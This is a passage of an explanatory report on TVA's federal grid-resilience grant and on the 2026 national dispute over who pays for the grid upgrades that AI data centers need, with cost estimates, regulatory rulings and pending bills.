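| States | Eight | Eight |
| Added grid capacity | 2,400 MW | About 2,500 MW |
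| Jobs | About 800 | About 800 |
| Local partners | Ten named utilities | "Local utilities" |
| Tie to the Southwest Power Pool | 800 MW | No mention |
| Solar | Thousands of megawatts | No mention |
| Wind | Up to 800 MW | No mention |
| Outages | 94 percent shorter in some places | Fewer, with no figure |
| Disadvantaged communities | 360, with $250 million in benefits | No mention |

Even the small difference in capacity is probably due to rounding. DOE said TVA's GRIP and SPARK projects would together add more than 4,300 MW. Subtracting the 1,900 MW for SPARK leaves 2,400 MW, the 2024 figure.

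The changes in the description follow the change of administration. TVA promised "affordable, reliable and clean electricity" in 2024, while DOE promised "affordable, reliable, and secure power" in 2026. DOE also put lower electricity costs in its headline. TVA had done much the same when it announced its bid in June 2024, but not when DOE selected it that October.

If TVA rebuilds a line that was delaying a solar farm's connection, the farm can connect even though DOE's description no longer mentions solar. The order in which TVA builds the projects could affect solar more than the change in wording. TVA now plans much more gas and very little solar of its own, so it could start with the lines that its gas plants need.

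The omission of disadvantaged communities could have a more direct effect, because DOE has not said whether the final agreement will include the commitments in TVA's Community Benefits Plan. The towns will still benefit if TVA and its partners build the same substations and lines there.

### Whether the western tie survives

It is harder to tell why DOE didn't mention the tie to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the most distinctive part of the 2024 plan. DOE had good reason to avoid discussing wind power, since, according to KSL, the administration has pledged nearly $4 billion to buy back offshore wind leases. But DOE could have described the tie without mentioning wind, as it did in 2024.

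Several details suggest the tie is still in the plan. The new name refers to more than one market, and there are still eight states and 84 projects. If the 2,400 MW included the tie, removing it would have cut the total to 1,600 MW.

This evidence would be stronger if DOE had recalculated its figures. The name is adapted from the old one, and the estimates of jobs and customers date from an application that covered 57 more projects. DOE may have copied the rest from the 2024 file too. Danly's emphasis on the "existing transmission system" is also more consistent with new wires on old lines than with a new connection to another region.

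The tie has probably not been formally dropped, but it is one of the projects most at risk in the final negotiations. It is likely to be expensive, it needs cooperation from a utility outside TVA's territory, and TVA's 2026 resource plan no longer includes investment in wind. TVA could still justify the tie as protection against winter blackouts.

### Cost per kilowatt

The federal government would pay 43 percent of the cost of the 84 projects. The total cost works out to about $232 per kilowatt of added capacity, compared with $84 for TVA's SPARK lines.

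| | TVA's 84 GRIP projects | TVA's SPARK project | All 31 SPARK projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $581 million | $159.7 million | $5.25 billion |
| Federal money | $250 million | $79.8 million | $1.9 billion |
| Federal share | 43 percent | 50 percent | 36 percent |
| Added grid capacity | 2,500 MW | 1,900 MW | 23,000 MW |
| Total cost per kilowatt | $232 | $84 | $228 |
| Federal cost per kilowatt | $100 | $42 | $83 |

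TVA's SPARK project therefore looks unusually cheap, while its GRIP projects cost about the same per kilowatt as SPARK projects nationwide. Costs vary considerably within SPARK. PPL, the utility that hosted Wright in Allentown, is receiving $71.5 million for about 30 miles of line, nearly four times as much federal money per mile as TVA's project.

The GRIP projects cost more per kilowatt than SPARK, $232 compared with $84, but that does not necessarily make them wasteful. TVA will mainly use SPARK to upgrade lines that already have land and towers. The GRIP projects include new lines and probably new substation equipment, and some of the money will go toward shortening outages. A switch that restores power to a neighborhood within a minute can be worth its price without adding any capacity. At SPARK's $84 per kilowatt, 2,500 MW would cost $210 million, leaving $371 million for everything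 else the GRIP projects do.

The benefit of added capacity may also depend on where it is. A new 35 MW line to an industrial park in Aberdeen, Mississippi, helps the park and the town, while an extra 35 MW on a major transmission line can help a whole region, but only if that line is the bottleneck.

### Whether the projects lower bills

DOE did not estimate how much the projects would reduce electricity costs. They could do so by relieving congestion, for example. When a line is full, TVA has to run a more expensive plant on the far side of it, even if a cheaper plant has power to spare. If a stronger line let TVA replace 100 MW of power costing $45 per megawatt-hour with power costing $25, TVA would save $2,000 an hour, or $2 million over 1,000 hours a year.

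If the recipients borrowed the full $331 million on the terms used earlier (4.875 percent over 30 years), they would repay about $21 million a year. Spread over all of TVA's sales, that would add about 12 cents to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 22 cents without the grant.

The projects would therefore have to save customers more than $21 million a year to lower bills overall. TVA spent $4.811 billion on fuel and purchased power in fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes, so cutting that by less than half a percent would be enough. This is possible if the projects relieve the most congested parts of the network, but less likely if most of them are local lines and backup feeds, which mainly improve reliability. Shorter outages also save households and businesses money, but not on their electricity bills.

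### Who pays the $331 million

DOE has not said how TVA and the local power companies will divide the recipients' share, and the rules don't determine the split. The Department of Energy (2023) required a full match, which would be $250 million, so the recipients plan to pay $81 million more than required.

Rising prices could explain the difference. If the projects were expected to cost $500 million when TVA applied in April 2024, an increase of about 6 percent a year would have brought the total to $581 million by October 2026. The recipients would have to cover the whole increase, because the grant has stayed the same. But TVA may also have offered more than the minimum from the start.

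The 2024 totals fit either explanation. Robinson and Horowitz reported that the 14 Grid Resilience grants in the second round totaled $1.75 billion, including $887 million in federal money, so the recipients were to contribute about $863 million. If TVA's group had already offered $331 million, the other 13 recipients would have been contributing about 84 cents for each federal dollar. That is quite possible, since some small utilities had to contribute only 33 cents.

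The split matters because TVA can spread its costs over a whole region, while a local power company has only its own customers. If the ten partners own a fifth of the work by value and get the same 43 percent from DOE, they would have to pay about $66 million. If they have 100,000 customers in total and borrow on the same terms, that comes to about $3.50 per customer per month. If TVA paid the $66 million instead, a typical household's monthly bill would rise by about 2.5 cents.

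TVA will probably pay most of the recipients' $331 million share, since it owns the transmission system and its partners are small. Athens, Tennessee, plans to borrow $4 million for work that may be connected to the grant. If all ten partners spent that much, they would cover $40 million, or 12 percent of the share. A Missouri utility outside TVA's territory may also contribute if it builds its end of the western tie.

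### Whether the grant changes what gets built

TVA could afford the projects without DOE. The $581 million total is about 4.5 percent of the more than $13 billion that TVA plans to invest through fiscal 2029, and the federal part is about 1.9 percent. These percentages are rough, partly because *U.S. TVA Board Adopts Spending Plan, Commits to Shielding Smaller Customers* (Egan, 2026) describes the $13 billion as covering maintenance as well as capital projects. Also, the local power companies' spending is not part of TVA's budget, and some of the work could continue after 2029.

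At its fiscal 2026 rate, TVA spends more than the $250 million grant on capital projects every three weeks. Its net income that year was $2.121 billion, more than eight times the grant. Shober quotes TVA's chief financial officer, Tom Rice, telling the board in November that TVA had qualified for just over $400 million in tax credits over three years and was investing them in its system.

But even with the money, TVA might not have spent it on these projects. It has to choose among power plants, major lines and repairs across seven states, and a second feed for a small town in Mississippi may never become a priority. The grant changes that choice by covering 43 percent of the cost of certain projects and none of the cost of the alternatives.

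Wright's remark about SPARK therefore applies to the 84 projects too, though it was not about them. A utility can consider a project for years without committing to it. A grant may then lead the utility to build the project, or it may pay for something the utility was about to do anyway. DOE should be better able to judge this for the 84 projects, because TVA had to explain in its application why its ordinary planning had not already solved the problems. DOE has not published that explanation.

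Without the grant, TVA would probably continue urgent transmission work at its customers' expense, as Sacramento's utility did after DOE canceled its grant. It might keep less urgent projects as goals without a fixed timeline, as Alliant Energy did. Its smaller partners might have to reduce their work or postpone it for years.

The grant may have slowed some projects down. DOE usually won't reimburse work done before an agreement, so a utility that expected in 2024 to get federal money for a substation had good reason to wait to start work. The list still has 84 projects two years later, which fits this explanation, though DOE may not have updated the number.

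The grant probably affects when TVA builds its own projects more than whether it builds them, though it could easily determine both for a small city utility.

### Where the award stood in December 2026

Neither DOE nor TVA appears to have announced a signed agreement by early December 2026, and the October release doesn't give a date for one. In mid-November, DOE's page of GRIP projects still had information from December 2024, so it is too out of date to show whether the grant has run into problems or made progress.

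TVA has opened an environmental review that could help with some of the expansion work. Thunder 1320's *TVA Seeks Public Comment on Draft Generator Interconnection Environmental Review* (2026) describes a draft study of the transmission work needed to connect new power plants throughout TVA's territory. The public could comment from October 21 to November 19. TVA wants to study the common effects of this transmission work once and refer to the results when it reviews particular sites.

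The study, which is not specific to the grant, could shorten the reviews for any of the 84 projects that connect a solar farm or a gas plant but would do little for a neighborhood line or a backup feed to a substation. A project that needs its own environmental assessment would still have to wait for one.

No one has announced construction either. The projects closest to construction are probably those in Aberdeen and Amory, Mississippi, that DOE cleared in April 2026, assuming they belong to this grant. Those clearances cover only three of the 84 projects. The utilities could start on them soon after an agreement, while the western tie would need a route, land and a much longer review.

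## Autumn 2026: the dispute over who pays for shared grid upgrades

DOE announced TVA's award in the middle of a national argument about who should pay for power lines that data centers share with everyone else. Much of that argument concerns a promise that seven technology companies made in March 2026. The American Public Power Association lists the companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4 as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they agreed to:

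- build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers
- pay for "all new power delivery infrastructure upgrades to service their data centers"
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity
- invest in local communities and work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable.

The pledge is voluntary. President Trump declared it national policy, but the proclamation names no agency to check on the companies and sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Some utilities signed later, including TVA and Duke Energy, the largest utility in North Carolina. When Duke signed, the state's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, asked it to make the same promise in writing to its state regulator, "where it can be enforced", according to the North Carolina Department of Justice.

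A voluntary pledge can still matter when a utility needs a regulator's permission. In September 2026 the North Carolina Utilities Commission refused to let Duke build a $584 million gas turbine near a data center that Amazon is building. WHQR's *In rare step, NC Utilities Commission denies Duke Energy permission* (2026) reported that the commissioners wanted Duke to show how much of the power would go to data centers, how those customers would pay for it, and how Duke would comply with the pledge.

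The pledge also does not define an upgrade "to service" a data center, although more money depends on that phrase than on any other in the pledge. The phrase clearly covers a substation that only the data center uses, but it is unclear whether it covers a stronger line that also serves 40,000 households.

### The Senate investigation

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, began asking about these costs before the pledge existed. On December 16, 2025, they wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave (which rents out computing power for AI), and Digital Realty and Equinix (which lease data center space). The senators argued in *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role* (2025), from Warren's office, that utilities add the cost of expanding the grid to everyone's rates.

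Only the first four of those companies signed the pledge in March. OpenAI, Oracle and xAI also signed it but were not part of the investigation, so the senators' findings can't show whether all the signers are keeping the pledge.

The letters overstated one piece of evidence, a 267 percent rise in electricity prices near data centers. McCullough (2026), in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, found that this figure is for wholesale prices and that household bills have not risen nearly as much. McCullough also found that demand from data centers has raised utilities' costs and that customers have paid for some of the increase.

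The companies' answers, which the senators released in January, were friendly but imprecise. Google said it would pay for all the electricity it used and contribute to "other costs associated with growth", according to *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), also from Warren's office. *Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that Meta told CNN it funded "new and upgraded local infrastructure". A company could keep either promise without paying the full cost of a shared line 50 miles away. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix said they would support a separate rate class for data centers, an idea Google had called "discriminatory" in December 2024.

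None of the companies disclosed its utility contracts or the rates it pays, and the senators, who were in the minority, could not compel them to. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, told Nilsen that utilities and data centers often agree on prices in secret contracts rather than in public rate cases.

The senators published their report, *Power and Profits*, in October 2026. Popli (2026) described it in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* on October 8, five days before DOE's announcement about TVA. The report's main finding on electricity was that none of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for new infrastructure needed only because of its data centers. According to UA.News' *US Senate questions benefits of AI data centers*, the companies were willing to pay the direct costs of serving their sites but argued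 that new power plants and transmission lines could also benefit other customers.

One of the report's examples is in Louisiana, where the utility Entergy wants to buy a power plant in Richland Parish. Analysts believe the main reason is Meta's planned $50 billion data center, which would use about 4,500 MW, roughly four times the peak demand of New Orleans. The purchase could add $8 to $13 to an average customer's monthly bill. Meta denied that its project was responsible for the cost.

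### The but-for test

The principle the companies rejected is called the but-for test. Under it, a data center pays for any upgrade that the utility would not have built without the data center, even if other customers also use the upgrade. In the earlier example of a $50 million line replacement, the data center would pay the full cost instead of the $12.5 million it would owe if the utility divided the cost by use.

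The best argument for the test is that the data center's owner controls the risk. The owner decides whether to build, how much power to request and when to leave. Other customers have no say in these decisions but pay if the project fails. The test also gives developers a reason to choose sites where the grid has spare capacity. A developer who pays only a quarter of the cost of upgrades may choose a site that needs a $50 million line over one 20 miles away that needs no upgrade.

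Eliza Martin and Peskoe argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that ordinary rate-setting spreads the cost of the power system over all customers in the name of cost causation and gives utilities an incentive to pursue data centers at the public's expense. They believe data centers' power demands are too large for the assumptions behind this system, Floodlight reported in *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*.

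The companies also have a serious case, because a hospital or factory that connects later would use the new line's spare capacity without paying for the upgrade. The test also depends on who connects last. If a factory took the last 20 MW available without an upgrade a year earlier, it paid only the ordinary rate, even though each of its megawatts filled the line as much as each of the data center's. A data center also pays ordinary transmission charges for as long as it operates, which help pay for the whole network.

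The industry also disputes that data centers are getting a subsidy. A study commissioned by Amazon found that data centers cover the cost of serving them, according to TechRadar's *Tech companies have paid lip service*. Amazon has an obvious interest in that result, and it could be true on average while other customers still lose money on a particular line. Lucas Fykes of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told Floodlight that state commissions already have the expertise and authority to divide costs fairly. That argument is weaker where the contracts are secret, and it does not apply to TVA, which no state commission oversees.

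Some of the disagreement comes from applying the but-for test too crudely. The test can still be used on an aging grid if it accounts for replacements that were already due. Suppose the old line was due for replacement in three years anyway, at a cost of $35 million for one of the same size. The data center then caused only the extra $15 million for a larger line and the cost of spending the $35 million three years early, which is about $4.7 million at 4.875 percent interest. A careful but-for test would therefore charge the data center about $20 million rather than the full $50 million.

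Refunds could spread the cost of the spare capacity. The data center would pay first, and each later customer would repay it for the capacity they take. At $50 million for 200 MW, a factory that takes 40 MW would pay the data center $10 million. If no factory comes, the data center would bear the loss, which falls on the other customers under the companies' approach.

Even with refunds, someone has to decide what the utility would have built without the data center, and the utility knows most about this. A utility that wants to attract data centers has a reason to say the region needed a new line anyway. A regulator can check that claim against earlier plans, but only if the utility published them before the data center applied.

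### Minimum bills

Utilities and data center companies also disagree about minimum bills, which require a customer to pay for a set share of the power it reserved even if it uses less. Most of the disputed minimums are between 80 and 90 percent of the reserved amount.

Suppose a data center reserves 100 MW and pays $15 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand, or $18 million a year if it uses the full 100 MW. If its demand peaks at only 50 MW, it pays $9 million. It would pay $14.4 million if the utility billed it for at least 80 percent of the reserved capacity, and $16.2 million if the minimum were 90 percent. The utility has already built for 100 MW, so its other customers may have to make up the shortfall.

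A high minimum charge would make a new data center pay for capacity to run computers it hasn't installed yet. It would also reduce the savings from using less power, including during the few hours when the grid is under the most strain. If the utility can sell the unused capacity to another customer, it could collect for the same equipment twice. A minimum that rises over several years and falls when the utility finds another buyer would meet most of these objections.

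Four of the companies in the investigation will find it harder to object to a minimum bill, because they pledged in March to pay for power and infrastructure "whether they use the electricity or not". Taken literally, that means paying a minimum bill of 100 percent. But the same sentence of the pledge commits them only to "voluntarily negotiate" the rates, so they could still argue for a lower minimum.

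### Duke's settlement in North Carolina

In early October 2026, Duke reached a settlement on these issues with its largest customers and the Public Staff, the state agency that represents utility customers. According to T&D World's *Duke Energy Reaches Agreement on Data Center Customer Protections in North Carolina*, the parties included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the four companies that had signed the pledge and rejected the but-for test.

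Under the settlement, a large customer would pay in advance, with no refund, for equipment that serves only its site, such as a substation. For upgrades that benefit several customers, the customer would provide a deposit and a financial guarantee, such as a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't. The parties left for later study whether and how to charge data centers directly for shared upgrades.

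All of Duke's customers would pay for the shared upgrades while the data center repaid the cost over the length of its contract. WFAE's *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* (2026) reported that this would raise rates at first and might lower them later. But a data center that left early would owe only a fraction of its remaining balance.

If a data center was repaying a $50 million upgrade evenly over 15 years and left after five, about $33 million would remain unpaid. If the contract required it to pay half of that, other customers would have to cover the other half, nearly $17 million. The letter of credit would not reduce their share, because the bank guarantees only what the data center owes under the contract.

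Kendal Bowman, Duke's North Carolina president, said data centers would "pay upfront for all costs to connect to the grid". That is accurate if "connect" refers only to the equipment between the grid and the site. Nick Jimenez of the Southern Environmental Law Center told WFAE that the agreement did not guarantee that data centers would pay the full cost of new transmission upgrades. Will Scott of the Environmental Defense Fund called the agreement progress on the grid but said it failed to make data centers pay for new power plants.

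The settlement was a compromise more about risk than cost. The companies agreed to protect other customers from some of the loss if a project failed, but they did not agree that they should pay for a shared line.

State regulators did not adopt it as written. On November 16 the Utilities Commission set its own rules, which kept many of the settlement's terms but went further:

| | Settlement, October 2026 | Commission's order, November 2026 |
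|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New customers of 50 MW or more that use at least 80 percent of their peak demand on average | New and existing data centers above 50 MW |
| Equipment for one site | Payment in advance | Payment in advance |
| Shared grid upgrades | Deposit and guarantee, with repayment over the contract | Payment in advance for transmission upgrades built for data centers; talks on the industry's share of future costs |
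| New power plants | No separate charge | "Stranded generation charge" |

The order also requires data centers to pay for at least 75 percent of their projected monthly demand, as Smith reported in *N.C. commission approves Duke Energy rate increase*. That is lower than the 80 to 90 percent in dispute elsewhere. Smith also reported that environmental groups objected to giving the industry a role in talks on future grid costs.

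The commissioners justified treating data centers separately by citing the size and speed of their growth. They wrote that either the data centers or existing customers must bear the risk, and that existing customers "have no responsibility for the imposition of the risks", according to WFAE's *Duke Energy rates are going up next year* (2026). They also ordered Duke to track the cost of serving data centers as if they were a separate class, which should produce the kind of figures TVA's critics have requested but not received.

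The order only partly settles who pays for shared lines. Matt Abele, head of the North Carolina Sustainable Energy Association, told WHQR in *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan* (2026) that data centers would pay more of the transmission and distribution costs of serving them, but not all of those costs immediately.

Commissioner Donald van der Vaart thought the order was too lenient on power plants. Duke's new gas plants should last about 35 years, but data centers would sign contracts for 10 to 15. A data center with a 15-year contract must provide a letter of credit or similar security for the plant's remaining 20 years. Van der Vaart argued in a dissent that this relied on the hope that a departing company could pay. A letter of credit partly addresses that objection because the bank has to pay even if the company fails. But banks usually issue these letters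 for about a year at a time, and a company in trouble may not be able to renew one.

### The bills in Congress

Democrats and Republicans in Congress both say data centers should pay their own way, but they proposed different ways to make that happen. By late November 2026, there were three main bills:

| | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Savings Act | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act |
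|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Data centers of 100 MW or more | Very large electricity users | New data centers of 20 MW or more |
| Shared upgrades | Full added cost of any upgrade needed to serve the data center | Large users may choose to fund major transmission upgrades | Added cost, plus a share of the existing network |
| Force | Regulators must consider the rule but can reject it | FERC must write binding rules | Binding |
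| Progress | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate | Introduced in the Senate | Passed the Senate |

The Ratepayer Protection Act would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). Under that standard, a data center's rates would recover "the full, incremental cost of any generation, transmission, or distribution upgrade" needed to serve it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. The data center would also have to provide financial guarantees. It would still owe the cost if it stopped buying power, according to Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades*.

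This standard is close to the but-for test, but regulators would only have to consider it. They would have two years to decide and could reject it. The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 on September 16. Two weeks later, 57 senators voted to advance it, three fewer than it needed, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. All but four Democrats voted against it. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said Republicans "want it optional, which means zero", CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

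A federal standard can prompt a state to act, but some states have acted without one. Tom's Hardware reported that Oregon's 2025 law for data centers above 20 MW had raised their bills by 30 percent and lowered household power costs by 1.3 percent.

Democrats offered the GRID Savings Act as the tougher alternative to the Republican bill. It would be mandatory and enforceable, but its rule on who pays for shared lines would be narrower than the Republican bill's. According to *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, large users would have to pay for the facilities that connect them to the grid and could choose to fund "backbone" transmission upgrades in return for transmission service. KSL reported that the bill would make data centers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to serve them, but Heinrich's own description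 is narrower.

On September 30, the day Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, Heinrich and three other senators introduced the third bill. It combines faster permits for energy projects with binding charges for data centers, giving each party something it wanted. Harder (2026) reported in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* that, under the bill, data centers would pay both their share of the existing transmission network and the added cost of serving them. Federal policy has generally not allowed utilities to charge for both.

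Suppose the $50 million line costs $3.2 million a year to finance over 30 years, and the data center's ordinary transmission charge is $1.2 million a year. Under the usual federal approach, the data center would pay the larger amount, $3.2 million a year. Under the bill, it would pay both amounts, a total of $4.4 million a year. One industry official told Harder that parts of the bill were an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment" and could push developers to build their own power systems off the grid. That would reduce the need for new lines but also remove large customers who could help pay for the existing ones.

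The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19, after its sponsors amended it. EC&M's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Accelerate Energy Infrastructure Development* reported that the final version still required large data centers to pay more of the cost of transmission and grid upgrades. Some of the details Harder described may have changed.

The November elections made the bill's future harder to predict. Trump has said he would sign it, but the House has to pass it first. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker when Democrats take control in January, said through his office that the bill "falls short", according to The Korea Times' *Senate weighs sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections* (2026). Some Democrats would rather wait and write a bill that does less for fossil fuels.

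All three bills expire if they do not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Siegel (2026) reported in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that Heinrich planned to push his data center legislation if Democrats won the Senate. They did, but a new bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Which of these rules would reach TVA

TVA has signed the pledge, but only its own board decides whether TVA is keeping it. North Carolina's order does not apply to TVA, even in the small part of the state that TVA supplies.

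The Ratepayer Protection Act would apply to utilities outside state regulation as well as to state commissions, BTW Media reported. PURPA also treats TVA as the regulator of the local power companies whose rates it sets. TVA's board would therefore have to consider the standard, but could decide against it.

The bill, which Schumer called toothless, could still matter to TVA's critics because it could force TVA to explain more than it has so far. PURPA generally requires public notice, a hearing and a written decision based on evidence when a utility or regulator considers one of its standards. TVA adopted its data center rate in August 2026 without showing the public how it had calculated the rate.

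The GRID Savings Act probably would not affect what TVA charges, because it would work through FERC, which does not set TVA's power rates. Congress could extend the rules to TVA by name, but Heinrich's announcement does not mention doing so.

It is less clear how the data center charges in the Senate-passed bill would apply to TVA, which could fall outside them if Congress left enforcement to FERC and state commissions. The bill's permitting rules are more certain to affect TVA because, as a federal agency, it has to review the environmental effects of its own projects. Opponents would generally have 150 days to challenge a review in court. According to National Law Review's *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, which describes the bill as introduced, a court that found a flaw would usually send the review back without stopping the project. TVA could therefore get quicker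 approval for new lines without having to change who pays for them.

The but-for test would also not cover lines that TVA strengthened before a data center arrived. If TVA finishes one of the 84 grant projects in 2029 and a data center connects to that line in 2030, the data center would not have caused the upgrade and would owe nothing extra for it. Its ordinary rates would help cover only the recipients' share of the line, because federal taxpayers would already have paid about 43 percent of the cost.

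## How much of the cost of the grid is due to AI

Estimates of what data centers add to other people's electricity costs range from nothing to tens of billions of dollars, partly because they measure different things. A new data center can lead to spending on:

- power plants, including payments that keep existing plants available
- lines and substations that the data center shares with other customers
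- equipment that serves only the data center, such as its own substation.

These costs can rise independently, so an estimate of one is a poor guide to the others. A 100 MW data center next to a large substation with spare capacity may need a new power plant but few new lines. In a region with surplus power plants and a congested local line, the same data center could need new lines but no new plant.

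### The $29 billion estimate

The most widely quoted figure is for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. TVA is not part of PJM. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) reported an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that data centers had cost PJM's customers about $29 billion over roughly two years. Utility Dive (2026) put the figure at $29.4 billion and noted that it covers only generating capacity, which means none of the money is for power lines.

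PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year. All winners receive the same price, which generally depends on the most expensive offer PJM needs to meet its demand forecast. The monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, estimated how much less four of these auctions would have cost without data centers. PJM held the auctions over about two years, but customers pay the cost over four, from June 2025 to May 2029.

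Suppose PJM needs 100 MW and can get it for $100 per megawatt per day. A data center adds 5 MW of demand, and the only plant left charges $150 per megawatt. PJM now pays that price for all 105 MW, so the daily cost rises from $10,000 to $15,750. The data center pays $750 for its 5 MW, which covers the cost of the extra plant. Everyone else pays $15,000, 50 percent more than before, and the additional $5,000 goes to plants that already existed.

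A data center can therefore pay its full share and still raise other people's bills. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that technology companies cannot keep their pledge to protect customers under PJM's current rules. He wants PJM to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction. TVA does not hold capacity auctions. It sets prices to recover its own costs, so in the same example it would have to recover only about $750 more.

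Much of the $29.4 billion is for data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel some of those projects, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need. The higher prices have brought few new plants so far. The latest auction secured only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity, Power Magazine reported.

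Industry-funded research gives a lower estimate. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which the firm E3 produced for the Data Center Coalition, attributes about half of the price increase in the auction for the year beginning in June 2025 to growth in demand, mostly from data centers. It attributes the other half to changes such as plant closures and new auction rules. Half of the increase would be billions of dollars, but at most $7.4 billion, because the whole auction cost $14.7 billion. The monitor's figure was $9.3 billion, according to RTO Insider. E3 looked at growth from one auction to the next, while the monitor also removed existing data centers.

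PJM also cautions that customers pay less than an auction's total, because some utilities own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

### What it means for a household

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimated that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale costs in the first seven months of 2026, or 9 percent of the total. If utilities passed this on evenly, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10.50 more a month.

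NPR reported a higher estimate for Maryland, where customers pay about $168 to $216 more a year ($14 to $18 a month), primarily because of data centers. NPR gave no source or method for the estimate, which may include higher local prices or costs other than generating capacity. Its order of magnitude is reasonable for Maryland, but it isn't evidence about the cost of power lines or about bills in Tennessee.

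One widely shared forecast is much harder to believe. A release from Senator Chris Van Hollen's office, *Van Hollen Leads New Bill to Ensure Americans Aren't Footing the Bill*, cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that data centers will add $70 a month to the average PJM household's bill by 2028 through capacity costs alone. But the latest capacity auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, cost $16.4 billion. Even if data centers caused all of that cost, it would come to $20 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, when spread over the 820 million megawatt-hours PJM's customers used in the year to July 2026. Households may pay more than an even share because they use a lot of power at peak times, but probably not three and a half times as much.

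### Equipment for one data center

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has tried to measure what other customers pay to connect data centers. Its *Connection Costs* (2025), by Mike Jacobs, uses the plans that utilities present to PJM to identify transmission projects needed only to connect data centers, then examines who would pay for them.

Jacobs found 130 such projects in seven states in 2024, costing a total of $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 of them, at a cost of almost $2 billion, and Ohio had 37, at $1.3 billion. The utilities said the customer would pay for six of the 130. They added the cost of the other 124, about $4.3 billion, to the transmission costs that all their customers share. Many of the connections cost between $25 million and $100 million and include equipment on the data center's own property, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers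 Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*.

The cost of equipment built for a single customer should be the easiest to assign, but federal and state regulators split the job. FERC oversees transmission rates, and each state divides the resulting total among retail customers. That total doesn't show which customer needed which substation. *Extracting Profits from the Public* identifies this regulatory gap as one of the main ways other customers end up paying for data centers. TVA's board sets TVA's rates itself, so it can trace each cost to its source if it wants to.

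Van Hollen's office cites a later UCS count of at least $4.6 billion for 2024 and $3.1 billion for 2025. The $7.7 billion total is the cost of construction, which customers repay over decades, so it can't be compared directly with the $29.4 billion for generating capacity. Repaying it on the loan terms used earlier would cost about $494 million a year, or about 60 cents a month for a typical household if all of PJM's customers shared the cost. The actual amount is higher in Virginia and Ohio, because customers pay for local projects in their own utility's area. Investor-owned utilities also earn a profit on what they build.

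Data centers also pay ordinary transmission charges, so these figures don't show that other customers are worse off. PJM's customers paid about $15.7 billion for transmission in the year to July 2026, or roughly $100,000 for each megawatt of peak demand. At that rate, a 100 MW data center would pay about $10 million a year. The average connection in Jacobs's list cost $33.5 million, or about $2.1 million a year on the same loan terms. Even if a private utility's financing cost twice as much, the data center would pay more in transmission charges each year than the yearly cost of its connection.

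Whether households benefit from the difference depends on how the utility divides its revenue. Jacobs cites a Pennsylvania utility that uses revenue from data centers to lower rates only for its largest customers. Households lose money if they help pay for the connection but get none of the revenue.

Many utilities have since started asking data centers for deposits or long contracts. Jacobs (2026), in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, calls this a half-measure. A deposit protects other customers if the data center fails, but it doesn't change who pays for the connection if the data center succeeds.

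### Shared lines

There is much less evidence on the cost of shared lines, which is the kind of cost most relevant to TVA's 84 projects. *Maryland Lawmakers Urge Federal Regulators to Stop Shifting Data Center Costs* (Brown, 2026) reports that Maryland members of Congress asked FERC to block $1.6 billion in projected transmission costs that they blamed on data centers. That figure comes from one state's dispute, and no one can scale it up to the country without knowing what the lines are for.

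PJM's wholesale costs show how small a part transmission has played in recent price increases. The figures are for January to July of each year, in dollars per megawatt-hour:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | 65 percent |
| Generating capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | 30 percent |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | 3 percent |
| Other | $1.71 | $2.34 | 2 percent |
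| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | 100 percent |

Transmission costs could still rise considerably. Lines take years to plan and build, and utilities spread the cost over decades, so a construction boom shows up slowly in bills.

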